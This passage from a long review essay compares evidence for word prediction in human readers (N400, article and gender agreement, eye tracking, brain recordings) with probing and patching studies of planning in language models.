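- Swapped nouns: "which customer the waitress served" against "which waitress the customer served" (120 pairs).
- A replaced noun: "which illustrator the author had hired" against "which readers the author had hired" (120 pairs).
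- A changed verb form: "The hearty meal was devoured" against "The hearty meal was devouring" (96 pairs).

In people, replacing a noun affects the N400 but swapping nouns or changing the verb form typically does not. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much more surprising the model found the verb in the implausible version:

surprisal effect = surprisal(verb | implausible context) − surprisal(verb | plausible context)

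If a model gave "served" a probability of 0.2 when the waitress was the subject and 0.05 when the customer was, the effect would be 2 bits. An effect of zero would mean that the roles did not affect the model's prediction.

The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was insensitive to swapped nouns but clearly sensitive to replaced ones, much like the human N400. The larger models detected swapped nouns better, but still less well than replaced ones. All the models differed from people on the verb forms, where the models showed their largest effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that people use a general notion of roles in both kinds of reversal, while the models rely on cues from particular words. However, the verb-form comparison is less well controlled than the others, because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words with different frequencies, and a model may have learned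 only that meals are rarely the subject of "devouring".

The researchers also trained probes to tell from a model's hidden state at the verb whether the verb was plausible. With the swapped and replaced nouns, probes on the smallest GPT-2 did little better than chance. Accuracy was about 70% on a medium-sized GPT-2 and on Google's BERT, and 80 to 90% on RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT. These probes read the hidden state after the model had received the verb, so they could have detected the model's equivalent of integration. BERT and RoBERTa can also use words that come after the verb. GPT-2's surprisal depends only on the words before the verb, so it is better evidence about prediction.

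Lee and colleagues tested whether the results were weak because the models failed to track which noun was the subject. They found the part of the attention mechanism that connected verbs most strongly to their subjects. In the smallest GPT-2, this part gave the subject about 53% of its attention and the object about 18%, whether or not the nouns were swapped. The model seems to have had information about the nouns' roles but made little use of it in its prediction. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the prediction changed.

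Lee's dissertation includes the same experiments and concludes more broadly that models lack the human distinction between generating expectations and integrating new words. That conclusion seems too strong. The models tested were all available by 2019 and are tiny by current standards, and even among them, the larger ones were more sensitive to swapped nouns. The human pattern they failed to match also depends on the task, as Lee's experiment with the mixed trials suggests.

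A model could also succeed on these sentences without representing who served whom. Swapping "waitress" and "customer" changes which noun is closer to the verb, so the model could prefer "served" after "the waitress" only because those words often occur close together. The German sentences avoid this problem because their nouns stay in the same positions and only the case endings change. Role reversals with fixed positions would be better test items for planning, since they rule out both simple association and association that favours nearby words.

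### Associations that run backwards

Even with fixed positions, a measurement after the verb could reflect integration. Psychologists who study word priming have a control for this problem. In a typical priming experiment, a person sees one word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and decides whether the target is a real word. People respond faster to "bear" after "panda" than after an unrelated word.

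Researchers usually consider three explanations. In spreading activation, "panda" automatically activates words linked to it in memory, including "bear". In expectancy, the person uses "panda" to think of likely targets. In semantic matching, after "bear" appears, the person notices that the two words are related. This helps because a made-up string would not be related to "panda", so the relation suggests that the answer is "yes".

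Spreading activation and expectancy can both prepare the person for "bear" before it appears, whereas semantic matching can begin only afterwards. Backward associates help distinguish benefits that arise before a word appears from those that arise after it. For example, "stork" makes many people think of "baby", but the reverse is rare. If "baby" comes first and still speeds up the response to "stork", the benefit presumably arises after "stork" appears. Activation might spread back from "stork" to "baby", or the person might notice that the words are related, but neither process would involve predicting "stork".

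Koriat (1981) found that such pairs speed up responses. Chwilla, Hagoort and Brown (1998) also found faster responses, along with a smaller N400, regardless of the length of the pause between the words. They attributed both effects to semantic matching. They ruled out expectancy because the prime gave people no reason to expect the target, and spreading activation because their earlier work suggested that it does not affect the N400. The second argument is weaker because it depends on a contested view of what the N400 measures. Either way, their results count against treating a smaller N400 as proof of prediction.

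Later attempts to separate the processes have had mixed success. Heyman and colleagues (2015) reported that priming from forward associates disappeared when people had to hold difficult material in memory, while priming from backward associates remained. This suggested that prediction, unlike matching, takes effort. Heyman and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment and did not find the same pattern. The evidence that backward priming exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how it differs from forward priming.

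The argument also assumes that backward associates are one-way, which is hard to establish. Researchers usually measure association by asking people for the first word that comes to mind. Like a cloze task, this misses weak connections. Suppose that in a million sentences "baby" appears in 10,000, "stork" in 100 and both together in 50. Half the sentences with "stork" contain "baby", while only one in 200 of those with "baby" contain "stork". Hardly anyone would answer "stork" to "baby". But "stork" is still 50 times more likely in a sentence with "baby" than in sentences overall, where it appears once in 10,000. A reader sensitive to small probabilities could get some benefit from this before "stork" appears.

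Compound words make better backward pairs. "Bell" often comes just before "hop", as in "bellhop", but the reverse order is rare. If "hop" still speeds up the response to "bell", prediction is unlikely to be the reason, even in a very sensitive reader.

Because of the causal mask, backward associates matter in language models only when researchers measure at or after the target. Once "stork" appears, the model can use attention to compare it with "baby", just as a person might. A probe of the hidden state at the target therefore needs a control for retrospective matching, which backward pairs can provide. A probe of the hidden state at the prime avoids this problem, but it can still pick up ordinary correlations between the words.

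### Training on reversed text

Those correlations are symmetric in an important sense. In the example, "baby" makes "stork" 50 times more likely than usual, and "stork" also makes "baby" 50 times more likely than usual (from 1% of sentences to 50%). This is true of any two words A and B, because both ratios equal the same quantity:

P(B | A) / P(B) = P(A | B) / P(A) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

An early word carries as much information about a later word as the later word carries about it. Direction also makes no difference to the probability of a whole text. The probability of "fly a kite" is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and working backwards from "kite", with each word's probability given the words after it, yields the same product. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same total surprisal in both directions.

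The surprisal of individual words can still differ between the two directions. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9. When "3 × 4 = 12" is read forwards, each factor is one of nine equally likely digits and has a surprisal of about 2.2 nats (nats are like bits but use the natural logarithm). The answer has a surprisal of zero because the factors determine it. When the equation is read backwards, the 2 has a surprisal of 1.91 nats and the 1 has 1.10. The 4 has 1.39, since 12 could be 2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 or 4 × 3, and the 3 then has zero. The total is about 4.4 nats in both directions.

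To see whether real models come close to this symmetry, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. For models with 405 million parameters and 256 tokens of context, average surprisal on English was 2.88 nats per token for the forward model and 2.902 for the backward model, a difference of 0.76%. In French the difference was 2.65%. The forward model also did better in the six other languages of the main comparison.

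The researchers also reversed two of the datasets letter by letter, built new tokens from the result, and found the same advantage for the original direction. The difference was therefore not a side effect of how they had divided the text into tokens. Claude Shannon had seen something similar in people in 1951. Guessing the previous letter of a text felt much harder to them than guessing the next one, but their scores were only slightly worse.

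The backward model performs nearly as well as the forward model, which matters for research on planning. After reading "a kite" from right to left, a backward model can give "fly" a high probability because it has learned that the words go together, but nobody would say that it planned the earlier word. A forward model's hidden state at "fly" may contain information about "kite" because of the same learned association. Reversed training therefore shows how well words can be predicted from each other without any planning.

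The small advantage for the forward direction can be explained without planning. It grew as the context increased from 16 to 512 tokens, and it was tiny or reversed in the smallest models, so it seems to depend on relations between distant words. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some relations are easier to compute in one direction than in the other. They demonstrated this with pairs of prime numbers followed by their product. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from the product, so the forward model's total surprisal was about 22 nats, while the backward model's was about 30. With unlimited computing power, both would have reached about 17.6 nats.

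Language can differ between its forward and reversed forms even when forward and backward models have equal surprisal, so a model's average surprisal can't reveal this asymmetry. For example, "kite a fly" is strange English, even though a backward model can learn to produce "kite", "a" and "fly" in that order. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring the asymmetry directly by comparing a text's probability in ordinary language with its probability in reversed language. The result would be zero only if the two were statistically indistinguishable.

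What a model learns can also depend on direction. *LEDOM* (2025) describes models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters trained in reverse on 435 billion tokens, along with matching forward models. The reverse models were good at producing plausible premises for a given conclusion and questions for a given answer, and they made systematically different errors from the forward models. Forward models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a weakness known as the "reversal curse". A control therefore needs more than symmetric word statistics, because two words may predict each other equally well in the training text while a particular model has learned the connection in only one direction.

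## Human evidence from before the predicted word

If experimenters measure a person's response before "kite" appears, any sign of "kite" has to come from the earlier words. The mask provides much the same guarantee with a language model. Finding something to measure is the hard part. Psycholinguists have tried readers' reactions to a small word whose form depends on the coming noun, listeners' eye movements towards pictures, and brain activity in the seconds before a word.

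### "A kite" and "an airplane"

English speakers use "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) used this rule in the best-known experiment of this kind. They first asked people to complete sentence fragments. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", 86% of people continued with "a". When the fragment also included "a", 89% continued with "kite".

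Each sentence had two versions, one with the expected noun ("a kite") and one with a less expected noun that still made sense ("an airplane"). The two nouns always needed different articles. The researchers balanced how often the expected article was "a" or "an", so that the greater frequency of "a" would not distort the results. Thirty-two people each read 80 sentences at two words per second while the researchers recorded their N400.

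The important word is the article because, as Kamide explains, "a" and "an" have the same meaning, so both should fit equally easily into a story about a breezy day. If readers still find "an" harder, they must have been expecting a word that doesn't follow "an", and "kite" is the obvious candidate.

DeLong and colleagues sorted the articles into ten groups by cloze probability, averaged the N400 within each group, and correlated the averages with the cloze probabilities. They did the same for the nouns. Less probable articles and nouns both produced a larger N400. The researchers concluded that readers had activated "kite", including its initial sound, before seeing it, and that how strongly they activated it depended on the word's probability.

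An effect at the article shows only that readers expected "a". Someone who has often read "fly a" could expect "a" after "fly" without thinking of a kite. Concluding that readers predicted "kite" also requires assuming that they expected "a" because they expected "kite".

### Nine laboratories, 334 readers

When nine laboratories repeated the experiment, Nieuwland and colleagues doubted the original statistics. The group of least probable words had contained 37.5% of the data and the group of most probable words only about 4%, yet each counted as one of ten points. Correlations based on ten points are also very uncertain. One of the original correlations was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92. The laboratories therefore preregistered two analyses, one that copied the original and one that used every trial.

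In the copied analysis, no laboratory found the article effect at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had found it, and two laboratories found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The single-trial analysis estimated how much smaller the N400 is for a word with a cloze probability of 100% than for one with a cloze probability of zero. For nouns, the estimate was 2.22 microvolts (confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69). For articles, it was 0.29 microvolts (−0.08 to 0.67), so the true effect could be zero. The original article effect was about 1.25 microvolts.

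Even the 0.29 microvolts may not have been a reaction to the article. The researchers found a similar trend of 0.16 microvolts between 500 and 100 milliseconds before the article appeared, when readers had seen the same words in both versions. After they corrected for voltage differences during the half second before the article, the estimate fell from 0.29 to 0.14 microvolts.

The participants did know the rule. In a second task, they read short sentences such as "David found an apple" with either the right or the wrong article. Nouns after a wrong article produced a clear P600 in every laboratory.

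Integration can easily explain the noun effect, so the evidence for prediction depended on the articles. Nieuwland and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence that readers routinely activate the sound of a coming noun. They did not conclude that readers never predict. They argued that any article effect is too small for a typical experiment with about 30 participants to detect reliably.

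Reviewers of Nieuwland and colleagues' paper raised two points that also apply to the original experiment. They asked why an unexpected article should change the N400, given that the rule violations in the second task had changed the P600. They also noted that the average can be graded even if each reader's predictions are not. If 60% of readers fully predict "kite" and the rest predict nothing, the average will look as if everyone had predicted it at 60% strength.

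### The dispute over a small effect

Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, responded to an early version of the replication. They pointed out that DeLong and colleagues had mixed 116 filler sentences with the 80 test sentences, while the nine laboratories had used no fillers. The difference probably doesn't explain the missing effect, because without fillers every sentence contained an article followed directly by a noun, which should have encouraged readers to predict nouns.

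Their main objection was to using raw cloze probability. Yan and colleagues argued that the response to an article should depend on how much it changes the reader's expectations about what comes next. They measured this with a quantity called Bayesian surprise:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(noun | context, article) × log₂ [P(noun | context, article) / P(noun | context)]

The sum runs over all the nouns the reader considers possible. If an article leaves their probabilities unchanged, every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. If the noun always came directly after the article, each noun would allow only one article, and the sum would reduce to −log₂ P(article | context), which is the article's surprisal. Yan and colleagues therefore used surprisal to approximate the sum.

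The choice between cloze and surprisal matters most for improbable articles. Articles with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 differ in surprisal by 2.3 bits, while the same gap in probability between 0.82 and 0.90 is a difference of only 0.13 bits. Yan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the nine laboratories using surprisal instead of cloze and found that it was significantly related to the N400 at the article.

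Surprisal is preferable for good independent reasons, but Yan and colleagues tried it after the planned analysis had failed, which makes the result weaker than a preregistered one. Their conclusion was also more modest than the original study's. They held that both studies fit the idea that readers anticipate meaning, but that more work is needed to establish that readers anticipate a word's form.

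The original team replied in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading* (Urbach, DeLong and colleagues, 2020), which combined data from the 2005 experiment and two follow-ups from the same laboratory, a total of 88 readers and about 12,000 trials. The team fitted a regression at every time point and at all 26 electrodes, instead of choosing one time window and a few electrodes in advance. Articles with a higher cloze probability produced a slightly more positive voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after they appeared, mostly towards the back of the head. Urbach and colleagues think this small effect reflects the prediction of word forms.

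Urbach and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they already knew the results of all three experiments. They had also failed to find the effect in younger adults reading 3.3 words per second and in older adults reading two per second. But the two sides now agree on much. Urbach and colleagues accept that their original correlation could have been due to chance and that any real effect is small. The nine laboratories' confidence interval is also consistent with a small effect.

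Some newer evidence comes from the maze task, which measures response times as people build a sentence by choosing, at each step, between a word that continues it and a word that doesn't. After "You never forget how to ride", they might choose between "a" and "lack". Husband (2022), in *Prediction in the maze*, gave the nine laboratories' sentences to 40 people online and analysed the responses of 36. They took about 46 milliseconds longer to choose an unexpected article than an expected one, and 362 milliseconds longer to choose an unexpected noun.

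The article effect was larger in people who responded slowly. Without the five people who were slowest on the articles, it shrank to 19 milliseconds but remained significant. The effect was clear for "an" (65 milliseconds) and uncertain for "a" (22 milliseconds), although the difference between the two was not significant.

Husband suggests that readers need time to get from the idea of a kite to the sound of the word, and then to the right article, which would explain why the effect is hard to find at normal reading speeds. Participants in the maze task spent about 700 milliseconds on each article, compared with 500 in the brain recordings. However, the task may also encourage prediction, because having to reject a wrong word at every step gives people a good reason to think about what comes next. The result is therefore better evidence that readers can predict a word's form than that they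 usually do.

### "An old kite"

The experiment also has a weakness that testing more participants can't fix. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, which need not be the noun. A reader who expects "kite" and sees "an" can still expect it, because the sentence may continue "an old kite". Nieuwland and colleagues report that a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33% of the time in large collections of English text.

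Suppose, for example, that a reader knows either "a" or "an" is coming and expects the noun to be "kite" with probability 0.9 or "airplane" with probability 0.1. If the noun had to come right after the article, "an" would rule out "kite" completely. The surprisal and Bayesian surprise of "an" would then both be −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits.

Now suppose that adjectives are possible. Writers who mean "kite" use "an" 5% of the time, as in "an old kite", and writers who mean "airplane" use it 70% of the time, since some of them write "a small airplane". The probability of "an" is then

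0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.115

and the probability that the noun is still "kite" after "an" is 0.045 / 0.115, or about 0.39. The article is almost as surprising as before, at 3.1 bits, but the Bayesian surprise about the noun has fallen to 1.1 bits. Surprisal is therefore a good substitute for Bayesian surprise only if readers expect the noun immediately.

This makes the absence of an effect at the article hard to interpret. Readers may not have predicted "kite", or they may have predicted it without expecting it in a particular position, or they may have moved it one word later when they saw "an". Nieuwland and colleagues accept that either kind of flexible prediction could explain their result. They add that predictions about exact positions might fail too often in ordinary language to be worth making. However, a noun immediately followed every article in their experiment, so readers had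 80 chances to learn not to expect an adjective.

### Articles that agree in gender

Grammatical gender avoids most of this problem. In Spanish, the word for "basket" is feminine ("una canasta") and a word for "sack" is masculine ("un costal"). The article has to match the noun however many words come between them, so a reader who expects "canasta" and sees "un" knows that the prediction was wrong. "Un" and "una" also mean the same thing, so neither should be harder to integrate into the sentence.

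Wicha and colleagues used this design before the English experiment. Articles of the wrong gender produced a larger N400 when a drawing replaced the noun, but a later positive response when the sentences contained only written words. Most newer studies of Spanish reading have found something like an N400.

The Dutch results are less consistent. Van Berkum and colleagues (2005) played people a story about a burglar looking for a family safe that led them to expect the word "painting". An adjective meaning "big" came before the noun, and its ending either matched the gender of "painting" or did not. Mismatched endings produced a positive response within 50 to 250 milliseconds, but a large preregistered study later failed to replicate it. Other Dutch experiments found negative responses at various times and places on the head.

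In *Definitely saw it coming?*, Fleur, Flecken and colleagues review these studies and doubt that two of them recorded a response to the article. In both, the recordings for the two conditions began to diverge at the moment the article appeared, too early for the brain to have reacted to it.

Fleur and colleagues also considered two explanations for a gender effect. Readers may predict the article itself, so "un" clashes with the "una" they expected. Or they may predict only the noun, and the effect arises when they use the article's gender to revise that prediction.

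Dutch helps to separate these explanations because its word for "the" marks gender ("de" or "het"), while its word for "a" is always "een". Fleur and colleagues wrote stories in which readers would expect either "de kerk" (the church) or "een kerk" (a church). The first kind of expectation came from a story about where a religious family always goes on a Sunday morning, and the second from a story about what a family with a religious mother always looks for straight away on holiday. Both stories then continued with either "de kerk" or "het gebedshuis" (the house of worship), which has the other gender.

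Readers who expect "een kerk" are not predicting a gendered article, so "de" and "het" mismatch the expected article equally. The gender effect should therefore disappear in these stories if it comes from a clash with a predicted article, but remain if it comes from revising the predicted noun, because "het" is still evidence against "kerk".

The first experiment, with 48 readers, showed a gender effect, but it was unclear whether the effect differed between the two kinds of story. The difference looked largest at the very back of the head, so Fleur and colleagues preregistered that location and tested 80 new readers. The table shows the second experiment's change in voltage, in microvolts, when the article had the wrong gender.

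| Location and time after the article | Readers expected "the" | Readers expected "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Very back of the head, 300–400 ms | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Centre and back, 300–500 ms | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Front, 300–500 ms | +0.10 | −0.51 |
| Centre and back, 500–700 ms | −0.62 | −0.50 |

The top row fits the idea that readers predict articles, because the effect appeared only when they expected a gendered article. The difference between the two kinds of story was almost the same size as in the first experiment. The bottom row fits the idea that readers revise their predictions of nouns, because the later effect was about as large when they expected "een" as when they expected a gendered article. The result at the front of the head also fits revision, but it did not appear in the first experiment.

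Exploratory analyses added some support for revision. For example, when an article made an initially unlikely noun more predictable, that noun produced a smaller N400. Fleur and colleagues conclude that both processes occur.

Both count as prediction of the noun, since readers have not seen it yet. But if readers had "de" in mind, some of the activation must have come before the article. Revision after "het" is more ambiguous, because readers may have been thinking of "kerk" all along or may have started to consider particular nouns only when they read "het". The effect in the top row is therefore the best evidence here for activation before the article, though readers might expect "de" partly from familiar phrases, just as they might expect "a" after "fly".

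Gender is an imperfect test in Dutch too, because "het" also goes with the diminutive of any noun. A reader who expects "kerk" could still expect "het kerkje" (the little church) after seeing "het". But this exception is much narrower than the one in English, where "kite" can still follow "an" if any adjective that starts with a vowel comes between them.

### Looking at the cake

Eye movements show more directly what people expect. In Altmann and Kamide (1999), *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, 24 people looked at pictures while listening to sentences. One picture showed a boy with a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon. The sentence with it was either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only object he could eat, but he could move any of them.

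Listeners first looked at the cake before the word "cake" began on 54% of trials when the verb was "eat" and 38% when it was "move". On average, this first look came 85 milliseconds before the start of "cake" with "eat" and 127 milliseconds after the start with "move". People can take up to 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so listeners who heard "eat" must often have chosen where to look during the verb or soon after it.

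These listeners had to judge whether the sentence could apply to the picture, which might have encouraged them to guess ahead. In a second experiment, the researchers told 24 new people that they did not need to pay particular attention to the sentences. The figures fell to 32% with "eat" and 18% with "move". The average first look came 291 milliseconds after the start of "cake" with "eat" and 536 milliseconds after it with "move". The verb still made a clear difference before the noun, but on most trials listeners did not look at the cake that early.

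People might look at the cake simply because "eat" and "cake" are related words. Kamide describes a later experiment, run with colleagues, that makes this less likely. People heard "The man will ride the motorbike" while looking at a picture that included a motorbike, a carousel, a beer and some sweets. During the verb, they looked at the motorbike on 8.7% of trials, the carousel on 6.3%, the beer on 6.0% and the sweets on 5.9%. A carousel goes with "ride" and a beer goes with "man", but neither attracted noticeably more looks than the sweets. If the two associations had simply added up, people would have looked at the motorbike on about 6.4% of trials. Listeners therefore seem to have combined the meanings of "man" and "ride".

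An experiment in Japanese, where the verb comes last, tested grammatical roles more directly. Listeners heard "waitress", "customer" and "merrily" while looking at a picture that included a hamburger. The ending on "customer" marked the customer either as the recipient of something or as the direct object of the verb, as in "tease the customer". Listeners looked at the hamburger more often when the customer was marked as a recipient, before they had heard any verb. They used the roles of the two nouns early, which readers of the waitress sentences in N400 experiments often seemed not to do.

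The pictures may explain this difference. Readers of "which waitress the customer had" have to find a verb among all the verbs they know, while these listeners only had to choose among a few pictured objects. Nieuwland and colleagues make this objection to picture experiments in general. Someone who sees a cake has probably activated "cake" before the sentence starts, so hearing "eat" may just reactivate it. Knoeferle and colleagues showed how much a picture can contribute. They used pictures of strange events, such as a princess washing a pirate while a fencer paints the princess. Listeners looked at the right character before hearing the noun, although nobody would expect such events from general knowledge.

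Altmann and Kamide argued that the verb activates a description of what could come next, such as "something edible", and that listeners compare this description with the objects they can see. On this account, listeners anticipate the thing the sentence will mention, but not necessarily the word "cake". The experiment is strong evidence that listeners use a verb before they hear its object, but only weak evidence that they pre-activate a particular word from memory.

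### Brain activity before the word

Recordings of people listening to ordinary stories seem to avoid both the pictures and the specially written sentences. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record people listening to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to stand for the word. They then tried to predict the brain signal from the embedding at many moments before and after the word began. In simplified form, the analysis was:

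brain signal at time t = weights for time t × embedding of the word + error

Here t is zero when the word begins and negative before that. The researchers fitted the weights on some of the words and tested them on others. If the embedding of "kite" helps predict brain activity at t = −1 second, the recording contains information related to "kite" one second before anyone says it. Goldstein and colleagues found such information up to two seconds before a word began, and more of it when the word was predictable. They took this as evidence that the brain represents upcoming words in advance.

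Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock" in a story, the brain is usually responding to "Sherlock" half a second before "Holmes". The regression can learn to associate the embedding of "Holmes" with this response, even if the listener never thinks ahead. Words that are easy to predict from their context also tend to carry more information about that context, which would explain why the effect is larger for them.

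To test this, they repeated the analysis with measurements of the speech sound in place of the brain signal. The sound cannot predict upcoming words, yet a word's embedding still predicted the sound that came before the word. In natural speech, it did so better for predictable words. Both results that Goldstein and colleagues had taken as signs of prediction therefore also appeared in a signal that makes no predictions.

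Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and checked that their result held when they removed repeated word pairs, and when they removed from each embedding the information it shared with its neighbour. But the apparent prediction in the sound recordings also remained after the same corrections, including in the original podcast. Schönmann and colleagues explain that changing the embeddings cannot remove the relationships between words from the speech that people heard.

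One reviewer asked whether this distinction makes sense, since people learn the statistics of language and prediction may amount to using them. Schönmann and colleagues replied that encoding what has been said is different from generating what comes next. A sound recording, for example, encodes speech but cannot generate the next word. They propose that brain activity should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the next word than a passive record of the speech does. Their own brain recordings did not pass this test. They claim only that this method has not shown that the brain makes predictions, not that it makes none.

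In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) analysed the podcast data along with about ten hours of recordings of the magnetic fields outside listeners' heads. They too found information about a word up to a second before it began, even after removing the influence of the eight previous words from its embedding.

Azizpour and colleagues then tested whether the brain represents the word in the same way before and after it begins. If listeners activate "kite" in advance, weights fitted to the response after "kite" should also work on the activity before it. The researchers took the weights from about 300 milliseconds after the word began, when the response was strongest, and tested them at earlier times. They worked only shortly before the word, and this period could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the earlier signal. Most of the information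 before the word was in a different form.

Azizpour and colleagues conclude from this that the early signal is not pre-activation. Their conclusion is reasonable for most of the signal if prediction and perception use the same pattern of activity. But the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it is hearing, in which case the test would miss the pre-activation.

The evidence from the last 400 milliseconds is also less clear than the conclusion implies. The earlier activity overlapped with the later response there, but the overlap disappeared when the researchers removed everything the two shared. As they acknowledge, this step would also remove any pre-activation. The early signal that remained therefore does not depend on pre-activation, but the short overlap could still have been pre-activation.

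Another of their tests gave a clearer negative result. They tested whether adding the next word's embedding to the analysis helped to predict the response to the current word. A brain-scanning study by Caucheteux and colleagues had found that future words helped, but it had averaged embeddings over 1.5 seconds at a time, long enough to blur several words together. In the faster recordings, the next word improved the predictions only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, once listeners had started to hear the next one. Adding the previous word helped throughout, so the brain was still processing earlier words.

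Wang and colleagues had more success with controlled sentences. Just before a highly predictable noun, patterns in readers' brain activity indicated whether it would name something living. Azizpour and colleagues object that the experiment left a one-second gap before the noun, which may have encouraged readers to guess. Even brain activity that reflected only the earlier words might reveal which kind of noun was coming, because sentences that lead to a living thing usually differ from those that lead to an object.

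Schönmann and colleagues recommend less natural materials with tighter controls. The article experiments already have the most important control, since the two versions of each sentence are identical up to "a" or "an". Relationships among the earlier words therefore cannot cause a difference between the responses to the two articles.

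## Future words in a model's hidden states

Researchers can read a language model's hidden states at every position before a word. When a probe detects "kite" in the hidden state at "breezy", the model cannot be integrating a word it has already read, because the causal mask blocks that state from using later words.

But the mask guarantees only that the hidden state at "breezy" is computed before the word "kite" appears. That state contains information about the weather, and windy weather makes kites more likely. Suppose a model continues 1,000 stories, 100 of which mention a breezy day, and writes "kite" in 43 of the breezy stories and 9 of the others. Someone who knows only that the day is breezy can put the chance of a kite at 43%, compared with 5.2% for all the stories. A probe can use the weather in the same way, so it will seem to detect kites even in a model that represents only the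 weather. Brain recordings from before a word have the same problem, since even the audio of the preceding speech contains some information about the next word.

### The next few tokens

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York" and "City" as well as "New".

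The simplest method was a linear probe, trained on 100,000 tokens of text. It correctly predicted the token after the next one about 25% of the time from the hidden state at a middle layer. In a more elaborate method, the researchers copied the hidden state into another run of GPT-J, at the end of a ten-token prompt that they had trained to bring out information about later tokens. The second run produced the right token more than 48% of the time. A baseline that used only common word pairs was right 20.1% of the time.

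The higher figure may partly reflect what usually follows "New", because in the second run GPT-J received "New" before it had to produce "York". The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Later tokens were easier to read in such text, with accuracy ranging from 26% where GPT-J was less than 30% confident in its next token to 95% where it was more than 90% confident.

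Information about the token after the next was most accessible in the middle layers, while information about the next token was most accessible in the last layer. This could be because the model has to identify the arena's location as New York before it can predict "New". Information about "York" would then be part of the computation that predicts "New", and would fade once that prediction was made.

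Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how quickly such information declines with distance in ordinary text. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue passages from The Pile, a large and varied collection of text. For each layer and each distance ahead, they trained a linear probe to predict the token the model would write at that distance. They trained the probes on 1,000 passages, tested them on 200, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, accuracy at every layer of all three models was indistinguishable from that of a baseline that used only how common each token was.

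Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their work on rhyming couplets, where probes did much better at a similar distance. It shows that a model's hidden states do not generally contain an easily readable list of the words to come. But the test looks for exact tokens, and a linear probe can't learn much about rare words from 1,000 passages. A hidden state could indicate that a passage will discuss sailing but not whether the eighth token is "boat" or "the".

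### Properties of a whole response

General properties of a response may therefore be easier to find than particular words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
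- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option that it would choose in a multiple-choice question, after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of which had extra training to follow instructions. The probes were small neural networks, and the researchers reported results for the best combination of probe size and layer. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, most strongly in the instruction-trained models. For the other four properties, the probes clearly beat random guessing. They did worse on a dataset they had not been trained on, but still beat chance. In tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the larger models in each family gave better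 results.

Dong and colleagues count successful probing as evidence that the model plans its response. Two of the properties they probe for show that this standard is too generous. For example, a probe can predict that a model will answer a question wrongly, perhaps because difficult questions look different from easy ones, but this doesn't mean that the model planned its mistake.

Length raises a similar problem. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites a longer answer than a question about a date, and anyone who had seen enough of a model's answers could make a reasonable guess at the length. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline. Comparing the probe with a prediction made from the wording of the prompt alone would be more informative.

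When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. The researchers suggest that the models have plans they cannot report. A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned from many examples of each model's answers, while the models had been given a few at most.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at different points in a response. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They think the models make an overall plan, then concentrate on local wording, then return to the plan. However, they had trained these probes on the prompt and did not retrain them for each point, so the information may have been present throughout in a form the probes were not trained to detect.

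Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use any of this information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this for the animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories that led to the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect in every layer but the first, closely matching the earlier result.

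The researchers then used activation patching. For example, if one prompt led the model to write about a fox and another led it to write about a rabbit, they replaced the hidden states at the last token of the fox prompt, in all layers at once, with those from the rabbit prompt. If these states determined the animal, the model should then have written about a rabbit. Every model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases the animal did not change.

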